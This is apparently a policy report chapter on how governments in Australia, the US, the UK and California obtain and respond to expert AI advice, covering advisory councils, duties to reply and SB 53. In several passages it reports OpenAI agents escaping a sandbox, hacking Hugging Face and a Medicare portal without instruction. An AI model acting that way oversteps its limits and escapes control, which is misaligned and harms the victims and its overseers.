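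Company staff and Horizon fellows raise similar concerns for different reasons. The worry about Horizon fellows is that they share their funder's beliefs, since they owe it nothing financially. A manager on leave from a company may not share its ideology but owns part of it and expects to return. This conflict is easier to identify and to write rules against, and is probably stronger on any matter that affects the share price. Leaving the company altogether removes the financial tie but does not always end the suspicion. Collin Burns had left Anthropic before the government chose him to run the US centre, and he lost the post within days.

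### Sending officials to universities

A government can also send its own officials out to learn. Imperial College London ran a nine-month AI Policy Fellowship in 2025 for 20 senior British civil servants. They attended four in-person sessions, worked on a project related to their department and had an Imperial academic as a mentor. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes projects from bodies including the energy department, the business department and the Food Standards Agency. One fellow studied how to adapt "explainable" AI, whose reasoning people can inspect, for uses where failure could be dangerous. Others worked on using language models to summarise research evidence and on measuring the UK's AI capability.

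Seconding officials to work with researchers avoids several problems. The officials already know the clearance process and the minister's priorities, and nobody needs to arrange permission for them to see internal papers. Their employer doesn't change, so there is less reason to ask whose interests they serve. They also go back to the offices that draft submissions. Cohen and Levinthal's argument that specialists need informed colleagues suggests their return could be quite valuable. In the invented example, a drafter who had spent nine months with researchers would be more likely to keep the confidence interval in the summary.

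Nine months of part-time study won't produce someone who can test a frontier model, and most of the listed projects were about how government could use AI rather than about the dangers of the most advanced models. Imperial's account also comes from the people who ran the programme and doesn't compare the fellows with similar officials who didn't take part. One session taught the fellows to set a baseline before adopting an AI tool and to use random sampling where possible, and the organisers could apply similar methods to the programme itself. With more applicants than places, they could allocate places by lottery and later ask both groups to judge the same test result.

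Agencies also have to choose between depth and reach when they train staff. In the year or so before November 2024, OPM gave 14 introductory sessions on AI to nearly 18,000 federal employees. Those sessions could help a press officer or an economist recognise basic terms when clearing a document, but probably wouldn't prepare them to challenge a company's safety claims. Twenty officials with mentors might be able to challenge such claims, if they stay in jobs where the claims come up.

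In June 2026 an official at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) described plans for exchanges that would place federal workers in industry, possibly starting with NASA, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Officials placed in an AI company would learn far more about current models than they would from lectures. They would also get to know people they might later have to regulate, and might come back hoping to work for them.

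## Advisory councils in Australia and the United States, and the duty to reply

Fellows and secondees work inside the office that writes the policy options, while members of an advisory council usually keep their own jobs and meet a few times a year. Australia, the United States, California and the European Union have all appointed AI advisory councils. Some advisers on other subjects have a legal right to a reply, which raises the question of whether that right gets more of their advice adopted.

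### Australia's twelve experts

Early in 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's minister for industry and science, appointed 12 experts to advise his department on rules for AI. They first met on 2 February, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). The group included Bronwyn Fox, the chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, and experts in law and ethics. It was due to finish on 30 June.

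The experts had a narrow brief, which was to help the department "develop options for mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, according to the terms of reference quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). The government had already said it wanted binding rules of some kind, so the experts were advising on how to write them. They were well placed to advise because officials were drafting a paper and needed their knowledge.

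In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. The paper treated two kinds of AI as high-risk. The first was any use with serious foreseeable effects on people's rights, health or safety, such as software that screens job applicants. The second was highly capable general-purpose models, including frontier AI, whose uses and dangers nobody can fully foresee.

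Ten guardrails would have applied to the companies that build such systems and the organisations that use them. The guardrails included requirements to test models before and after release, keep a human able to intervene, let people challenge decisions made with AI, and keep records that an outside assessor could check. The paper offered three legal routes: amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law that other laws would draw on, or passing a standalone AI Act. A voluntary standard came out at the same time.

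It is unclear how much of this came from the experts, since the department wrote the paper. The department described developing the guardrails "in consultation with" the group, while InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* called the work a seven-month process led by the experts. Reactions from people involved suggest that the paper was at least close to the advice. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in the group, was "really pleased" to see it published, according to ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies and had also taken part, welcomed the proposal in a media release and urged the government to put the guardrails into effect before the next election (AIIA, 2024).

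### How the guardrails were dropped

The government opened another round of consultation instead, and no bill had appeared by the May 2025 election. The Labor government won, but Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister.

That August the Productivity Commission, the government's permanent advisory body on economic policy, urged ministers to pause work on the guardrails and introduce new AI laws only as a "last resort", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The commission wanted the government to find out first where existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, fell short. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and raise productivity by 4.3%, and worried that badly designed rules would put some of that at risk.

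Ministers followed the commission's advice. The National AI Plan, published in December 2025, avoided the mandatory rules and concentrated on "capturing the economic opportunities of AI", as Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reported. Ayres had earlier described the plan in almost the same words in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*. The government's National AI Centre also condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six recommended practices.

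The department understood the experts' advice well enough to turn it into a detailed proposal with three legal options, so a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for the decision to abandon the guardrails. The promise of economic growth doesn't fully explain it either, because ministers cited large gains both when they proposed the guardrails and when they abandoned them. The government's 2024 announcement of the guardrails, reproduced by Scimex, quoted an industry estimate that generative AI could add A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year by 2030, and presented clear rules as a way to help businesses take advantage of it.

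Between those decisions, a new minister had taken over and a second group of advisers had contradicted the first. The Productivity Commission's economists are experts too, so the decision was more a preference for one kind of expertise than a rejection of expertise. The commission also had the advantage of still being there in 2025 to make its case, whereas the 12 experts' term had ended more than a year before the decision. It's hard to say how much the commission persuaded Ayres and how much it gave him a respectable reason for something he already wanted to do, since the new minister and the new advice arrived within three months of each other.

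### The permanent body that never met

The 2024 budget had set aside A$21.6 million for reshaping the National AI Centre and for a permanent AI advisory body to succeed the expert group, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The published figures don't show how much of that was for the advisory body.

Information Age reconstructed what happened next from government papers that the Senate had ordered released. By February 2025 the department had chosen 12 nominees from 275 applicants, and Husic had asked the nominees for documents. They then heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. A policy adviser gave permission to tell the 12 nominees but not the others, who could be dealt with "on a case-by-case basis" if they asked. The department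 had spent A$188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process.

If the nominees had questions, officials were to follow a script explaining that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and that it was prudent to think about how best to get expert advice. This is an odd reason, since rapid change is usually an argument for having advisers. A spokesperson later gave a better one, that a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the board. The government meant an AI safety institute, whose staff would test models and look for gaps in the law so that ministers did not rely solely on outsiders.

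This argument has some merit, since a council that meets every few months can't test a model three weeks before release, and Australia had no testing team. But an institute inside a department is a poor substitute for a council when the question is whether the department is wrong, because its staff work for the minister, while a council of outsiders can publish advice that the minister dislikes. Alex Hawke, the opposition's shadow industry minister, made a different complaint in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (Hawke, 2025), arguing that businesses had lost their main forum on AI regulation while Ayres was promising unions a seat at the "top table".

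No law obliged the government to explain any of this. The public learned that the body had been dropped in December 2025, about four months after the nominees did, because the department had to answer a written question from an opposition senator. The Senate's order then made the script public. Parliament's ordinary powers partly made up for the lack of a duty to reply, but only after the decision and only because somebody thought to ask.

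### Australia's institute in 2026

The decision to set up the institute is much harder to trace. Papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law include a ministerial submission from November 2025 on how to announce it. Officials had supplied a draft media release, talking points and a list of interested organisations at the request of Ayres's office, and noted that the announcement would coincide with an industry group's event at the National Press Club. Officials blacked out much of the rest, citing exemptions for cabinet papers and internal deliberation. The released text therefore shows how the government planned the publicity but not what advice led it to choose an institute.

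The institute opened in 2026. A Senate committee heard that it would operate on a fraction of the funding of similar bodies abroad, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*, but Ayres told senators that it would have features comparable to those of its peers and could deal with the risks. On 1 April he signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on "collaboration on AI opportunities", according to briefing papers from the Department of Finance (2026). Like the arrangements in Britain and the United States, the memorandum depends on the company's consent.

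The government had promised to act on gaps in the law "if and as they emerge". An OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal later that year was the sort of event that should reveal one. If the institute does find a gap, it will advise the same minister who set the guardrails aside, and he will not have to reply publicly.

### The US National AI Advisory Committee

American law regulates advisory bodies more systematically. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, most groups of outsiders who advise the president or an agency must have a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings. Their advice is not binding. There were 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, 58% of them required by statute, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

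The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is one of the statutory councils. Congress created it in a law that took effect in January 2021, during Trump's first term, and the commerce secretary appoints its members. The U.S. Code lists 13 subjects for it to advise on, including American competitiveness, the workforce, safety and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". It must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. The section that creates it doesn't require anyone to reply to its advice.

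NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) sets the committee's size at nine to 35 unpaid members, who serve at the commerce secretary's discretion. They must meet at least twice a year. The charter puts running costs at about $750,000 a year plus the time of two employees. The first 27 members joined in 2022, and the Department of Commerce later added more. They came from universities, companies, non-profits and civil society.

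Because its membership and remit were so broad, the committee spent only part of its time on the risks of frontier models. In its first two years it produced 18 sets of recommendations, on subjects such as AI literacy, government purchasing and civil rights. It published findings on AI safety in May 2024. It also issued a statement that attention to existential risks should not distract from the risks AI already poses, a view many researchers working on frontier AI would have disputed. Together, these documents offered the president no single view of how dangerous the most capable models were.

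### Who can claim credit for an executive order

The committee's best claim to influence is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In a one-page summary of its impact, NAIAC (2024) stated that the order had put many of the committee's recommendations into operation. It listed eight measures, including chief AI officers in agencies, a White House council on AI, wider use of NIST's risk management framework, and a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers.

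Some of these would probably have happened anyway. The clearest example is the research pool, because the 2020 law that created the committee also set up a separate task force to plan it. The committee had also asked for chief AI officers, and it more plausibly influenced their creation. The order established them, and the Trump administration kept them. But the evidence for that influence comes from the committee's own account of its success, and other advisers were making similar suggestions to the White House at the same time.

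Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Most of the influence the committee had claimed therefore depended on an order that a new president could revoke with a signature. The chief AI officer role survived because the budget office's memo also required it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, still listed the role among agencies' obligations in July 2025, in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025).

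On 28 January 2025 the committee tried again with the new president, approving ten priorities for Trump's second term. In the draft, it called them near-term steps towards shared goals and hoped to begin "a sustained dialogue with the administration's AI leadership" (NAIAC, 2025). MeriTalk reported that one recommendation concerned a framework for evaluating models. It was sensible to present the advice as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI, and the draft also reminded readers that Trump had signed the law creating the committee.

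There is little sign of dialogue between the administration and the committee. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported model evaluation, but it gave the work to the US centre, and many others had proposed the same thing. According to NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated in July 2026, no meetings were scheduled, and anyone who wanted to know who the members were had to send an email. NIST was still inviting nominations and said that members "may also be asked" for recommendations on topics in the Action Plan. Under that arrangement, the administration would choose the topics on which the committee advised.

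The administration ended 150 advisory committees at science agencies in 2025, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). NAIAC is harder to abolish because Congress established it by law. But the law can't make a president interested in its advice, and the committee can't give any if it doesn't meet.

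### A reply that the law already requires

American law contains a general but rarely mentioned duty to reply. Under the U.S. Code, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of receiving a public report from a "presidential advisory committee". The act defines such a committee as one that advises the president. NAIAC appears to fit, since it advises the president under its charter, although Stuessy and Marchsteiner classify committees by who created them and would count it as statutory. If the duty applies, a reply to the ten priorities would have been due early in 2026, provided the committee formally submitted them.

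Compliance with this duty has been poor. GAO found in 1988 that the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, had sent Congress no such follow-up reports since 1980. Ten years later, *GSA's Oversight of Advisory Committees* (GAO, 1998) found that GSA was still not ensuring that officials prepared them. The law gives no one a reason to press for a reply. Committees have often disbanded after finishing their reports, GSA has no power over the White House, and members of Congress may not know that a reply is due.

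### The risk study from the president's council

The next test of American advice on AI will be a study by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump re-established the council in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council was quiet at first, and while Congress was considering the 2026 budget, the Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee complained that it had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science.

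It got its assignment on 15 October 2026, at the first formal meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had set up to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the council would evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
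- model control and accountability.

The third is the most striking, since Trump's June order on frontier models covered only cyber capabilities. "Model control" presumably includes whether people can keep AI agents from acting against instructions, a central question of technical AI safety.

The assignment has several of the features that Weiss thought advice needed. The task force asked for the report, it has decisions to make, and its 120 days end on 12 February 2027, so the advice should arrive while officials are still deciding. However, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The council could report that the dangers are serious to a task force that is not considering any particular measure.

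The council is also less of an outsider than NAIAC. GAO's 2025 review listed its co-chairs as two White House officials, the president's science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Senior staff of the US centre were reportedly to answer to two people, one of whom is the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. This could help the council see test results that the centre cannot publish. But an official who helps make AI policy will also help lead the study of its risks. A public report would at least let other experts check the reasoning.

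If the council does report publicly, the president will have to respond to Congress within a year, perhaps as late as February 2028. At the pace the UK institute estimated in April, AI's cyber abilities would double three times in that year.

### Two bodies that get answers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and waterways. It is independent of the Transportation Department and has no power to regulate anyone. Its main product is safety recommendations. When it sends one to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days by law to reply in writing and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. By the board's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on a little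 over 80% of the recommendations it has closed since 1967.

That figure slightly overstates how well the process works, because "acceptably" includes alternatives that the board considers good enough, and there is no time limit. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board called for technology that automatically stops a train before a collision. Congress did not require railways to install it until 2008, after another collision had killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished in 2020.

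Some refusals have been well argued. The board has long wanted children under two to have their own seats on aircraft instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department, declined to require this, arguing that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. The board still disagrees, but parents, airlines and members of Congress can read the argument and judge it. Australia's 12 experts never received an equally clear explanation about the guardrails.

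The Climate Change Committee has a comparable position in Britain. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must set legal limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", for five-year periods, about 12 years before each period begins. The committee recommends the level. Ministers may choose a different level but must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must respond by 15 October.

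Ministers set the first six budgets in line with the committee's advice, and the UK met the first three, which ran to 2022. The closure of coal power stations, a recession and the pandemic helped. The committee has had less success with the policies needed to stay within later budgets. In 2024 it judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts needed for the UK's 2030 target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

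The table sets these two bodies beside the others.

| Source of the advice | Who must reply | Time allowed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transportation secretary | 90 days | Just over 80% of closed recommendations acted on, counting all recipients |
| Climate Change Committee | UK government | By 15 October each year, with reasons if it sets a different budget | Six budgets set as advised, three met so far, later plans behind |
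| GAO, on agencies' use of AI | Heads of agencies | 180 days | 4 of 35 recommendations carried out after 19 months |
| US presidential advisory committees | President or delegate | One year | No follow-up reports to Congress from 1980 to 1988 |
| Australia's AI expert group | Nobody | None | Mandatory guardrails dropped |

### Duty or easier subject

The two bodies with the best records both have a right to a reply, but the rest of the table makes the duty to reply look less important. In December 2023 GAO sent 19 agencies 35 recommendations to do what existing law and orders on AI already required. Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, three partly agreed, four took no position and two disagreed with one recommendation each. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four recommendations between them. Nineteen months is early, since agencies usually carry out around three-quarters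 of GAO's recommendations within four years, but little had been done even though the agencies had mostly agreed and had recorded their answers.

The NTSB's own figures also give reason to doubt that the duty to reply is the main cause of the board's 80% rate. That rate covers recommendations to aircraft makers, railways, state governments and trade associations as well as the Transportation Department, but only the transportation secretary has a legal duty to reply. If the duty were the main cause, the overall rate should be much lower than the department's. The board's public database should allow a careful comparison of recommendations of similar cost and difficulty sent to the department and to recipients with no legal duty.

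Crash investigation has other advantages. The crash has already happened, so nobody has to be persuaded that it could. Investigators can usually recover the wreckage and recorders and agree on a cause, and the remedy is often a specific part, procedure or piece of training. The recipients are engineers who already know the subject, so they can understand and apply the recommendations. They also face lawsuits if the same fault causes more deaths after a public warning.

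Carbon budgets are also easier to accept than most advice because the committee recommends a single number for a period that starts more than a decade later, when the ministers who accept it will probably have left office. The government has fallen behind on the policies that make people change their boilers or cars, which affect voters now. Almost every MP supported the Act in 2008, and that agreement mattered too. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, which would also end the duty to reply.

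The subject of the advice therefore probably explains more of these records than the duty to reply does. Still, even when advice persuades nobody, the duty means that somebody has to defend a failure to respond. In Australia, it would have forced ministers to explain publicly why they preferred the Productivity Commission's advice to the experts'. That might not have saved the guardrails, but the experts could have answered those reasons while the consultation was still recent. In the United States, it would have shown whether anyone in the administration had read the ten priorities.

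The design of a duty to reply matters a good deal. The transportation secretary is a named official who must answer each recommendation separately by a short deadline, and the board publishes its view of whether the answer was good enough. British ministers face a committee that returns to the subject every year, and campaigners can take them to court. The duty on American presidents has a deadline but none of these other features, and officials ignored it for years without consequence. For AI, the European Union has moved some way toward the stronger designs by letting its scientific panel send formal alerts to the regulator.

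Most advice on frontier AI resembles the Australian guardrails more than a crash report, because it concerns harms that may never happen and asks for costly rules on powerful companies. But a growing share is closer to a crash report. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, there was a known event, a model that investigators could examine and safeguards that had failed. If an independent body investigated such incidents, and the responsible minister had 90 days to accept or refuse each recommendation, the body would work under conditions fairly close to the NTSB's. The British government's plans for reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents could provide the investigations, but Narayan's October speech did not commit ministers to answering the reviews' recommendations.

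## California's expert group and the law that followed it

California Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a group of AI experts in 2024 after vetoing a safety bill. He had no duty to respond to their advice, but a year later he signed a law that followed much of it. Legislators had by then cut a requirement for outside audits. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not have to report it to the state.

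### The veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required frontier AI companies to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to get an outside audit every year and be able to shut a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Some technology executives called them "science fiction", and OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill.

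Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That is an argument for a wider law, but the law he signed a year later also concentrated on the largest models. His objection therefore probably mattered less than the opposition from industry and Congress.

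### The expert group

Newsom asked three people to lead a group on frontier AI policy: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had already argued publicly against SB 1047, so at least one leader shared Newsom's doubts about it.

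Twenty other authors, many of them at Stanford or Berkeley, worked on the report. They drew general principles for legislation from case studies, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. They published a draft on 18 March 2025. In it they asked legislators to consider making companies disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models and protecting whistleblowers, as KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reported. They also asked legislators to assess whether the government needed a system for learning about harmful models.

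Anyone could comment by answering five questions on a web form. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, wrote *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in final form on 17 June, based its advice on the principle "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the expertise, so they should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims. Singer, one of the report's lead authors, later explained the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. A law that requires disclosure of evidence should make the next decision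 easier.

The group also concluded that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices with weapons and that people could lose control of models. Senator Scott Wiener quoted that passage in a press release for his next bill.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced that bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, before the group published anything. It began as a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, he announced that it would also require the largest AI companies to publish their safety practices. He credited the group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The legislature also cited the report in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.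 Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The table compares the group's main recommendations with the law. "Weakened" means the law does only part of what the group recommended, or less than the July version of the bill would have done.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model | Adopted |
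| Incident reporting | Developers report incidents to the state, but the definition is narrow | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers some employees but not contractors | Weakened |
| Outside evaluation | Developers disclose the role of any outside evaluators but need not use any | Left out |
| Thresholds that combine several measures | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Adopted |
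| Thresholds that officials can update | A state agency advises the legislature each year on changes | Weakened |

Even the transparency rule only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting a safety standard. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Several provisions became weaker over the summer. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have required companies to report incidents to the attorney general, allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a "large developer" without a new law, and protected contractors as well as employees. By September, the committee was listing a narrower definition of an incident, the loss of protection for contractors and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell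 (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The table understates how much the whistleblower rules narrowed. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments restricted who qualifies for protection. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not be covered.

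### What happened to the audits

SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and the expert group's draft asked legislators to consider independent evaluation. Wiener's new bill initially required companies to take part in third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*.

The final law lacks that requirement. With each new model, a developer must publish a report that describes the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that used none can comply by stating that in the report.

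The difference mattered after the Hugging Face hack. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the warning signs, Mission Local reported. OpenAI could not have ruled out those questions for an auditor with a legal mandate, though such an auditor might have found nothing worse.

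### Why the advice was used

Wiener's bill was already before the legislature, so nobody had to find a sponsor or begin a new procedure to act on the group's advice. The session ended in mid-September, so the June report arrived in time for amendments. Wiener also needed terms that Newsom would accept. He told KQED that he had worked very hard with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The report was a good guide to those terms because Newsom had commissioned it, and he would have found it awkward to veto his own experts' proposals.

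SB 1047 helps to separate these explanations. It had the same sponsor and legislature as the 2025 bill and a similar calendar, but Newsom vetoed it, so an active bill and a deadline were not enough. In 2025, the governor had commissioned the advice and the bill required much less of companies. Because both changed at once, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

The second difference supports a less flattering account, in which the experts recommended what was already politically possible. Newsom chose his advisers, and the recommendation that survived best was one that large companies could meet cheaply. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a state web page about the law, says that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The European Union's code of practice, published the day after Wiener announced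 his amendments, called for similar documents.

Politics in Washington may also explain the timing. Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the report appeared, as Fisher Phillips noted in *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The Senate rejected the ban on 1 July, eight days before Wiener expanded his bill.

But the experts didn't simply endorse what industry would accept, or legislators would have had less to remove. Within weeks of their report, Wiener's draft also changed in the direction they had recommended, which is fairly good evidence of instrumental use. Others were asking for similar changes, including the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, so the report can't be the whole explanation. It probably did most to make the law one based on disclosure rather than liability, while lobbying and the governor's preferences determined how strict it was.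 Correspondence between Newsom's and Wiener's offices that summer would be better evidence. If it shows that Newsom's staff asked to remove the audits, he was rejecting part of the advice he had commissioned.

### The office that receives the reports

Under the final law, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which co-ordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

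Cal OES gave the work to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which already shared information about cyberattacks with federal agencies, local governments and companies. The centre set up a secure portal where companies and members of the public can file the reports.

The centre's expertise is in defending computer systems. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an Anthropic employee said the state's security staff had used the company's models to find 40 vulnerabilities in a short time, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Those skills would help its staff assess a report about an escaped AI agent, but would be less help with a company's summary of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. If that summary relied on a test as small as the invented one, someone at Cal OES would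 need to ask about the sample size.

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who oversees the centre, mentioned no such specialists in his opening statement at the hearing. By November Cal OES employed at least one person who had studied frontier AI policy closely, Michael Chen, who had helped write Singer and colleagues' guide to implementing the law while at the University of Oxford. The number of colleagues working on this with him isn't public.

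Seven months after the law took effect, Snow told legislators that the centre was still establishing standard operating procedures to make sure the right agencies were involved when a company reported a serious event. After that summer's incidents, it had briefed developers on their reporting obligations. In November, Singer and colleagues were still working through basic questions for officials, such as which companies the rules should cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

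Nobody outside government can tell how many reports Cal OES has received. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any had arrived through the portal, he talked about OpenAI and Anthropic and gave no number. She also told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The public can see whether a company has published its framework, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

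### A hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face hack should have been an easy first case for the centre. OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a press account quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Cal OES had people who understood such attacks and a portal ready to receive a report.

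OpenAI didn't have to send an incident report, because the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer, and Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of all these incidents from voluntary public statements. Bauer-Kahan thought those statements were probably more useful than anything the law would have produced.

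This failure came from how narrowly legislators had defined incidents, which left the state little to verify. A larger and better-trained office would still have received nothing. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible in general, since a small break-in at an AI company doesn't concern an emergency office, but it is much harder to defend when a model breaks into another company without anyone telling it to.

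On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was suing OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. He could act without an incident report because OpenAI had already made the hack public.

### Critics and a second expert group

Safety advocates think Newsom should have signed SB 1047. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved state policy forward by an estimated two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought it could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but he was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

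*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the law's design. It argues that agencies should be able to set standards and hold companies to them, and that a law that needs new legislation to stay current would be a poor fit for Congress. This is less of a problem in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

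Industry objected mainly to states regulating at all. Chris Lehane of OpenAI warned that fragmented state rules would create friction and duplication. After the hack, however, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The experts' independence has become harder to defend. By November 2026 Cuéllar worked at Anthropic, which the law regulates. He took the job after the report, so the move doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2025. But trusting companies to design their own safety practices is easier to attack as an approach now that one of its three leading proponents works for such a company.

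Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026, ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also appointed a second group of experts:

- Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI;
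- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US centre.

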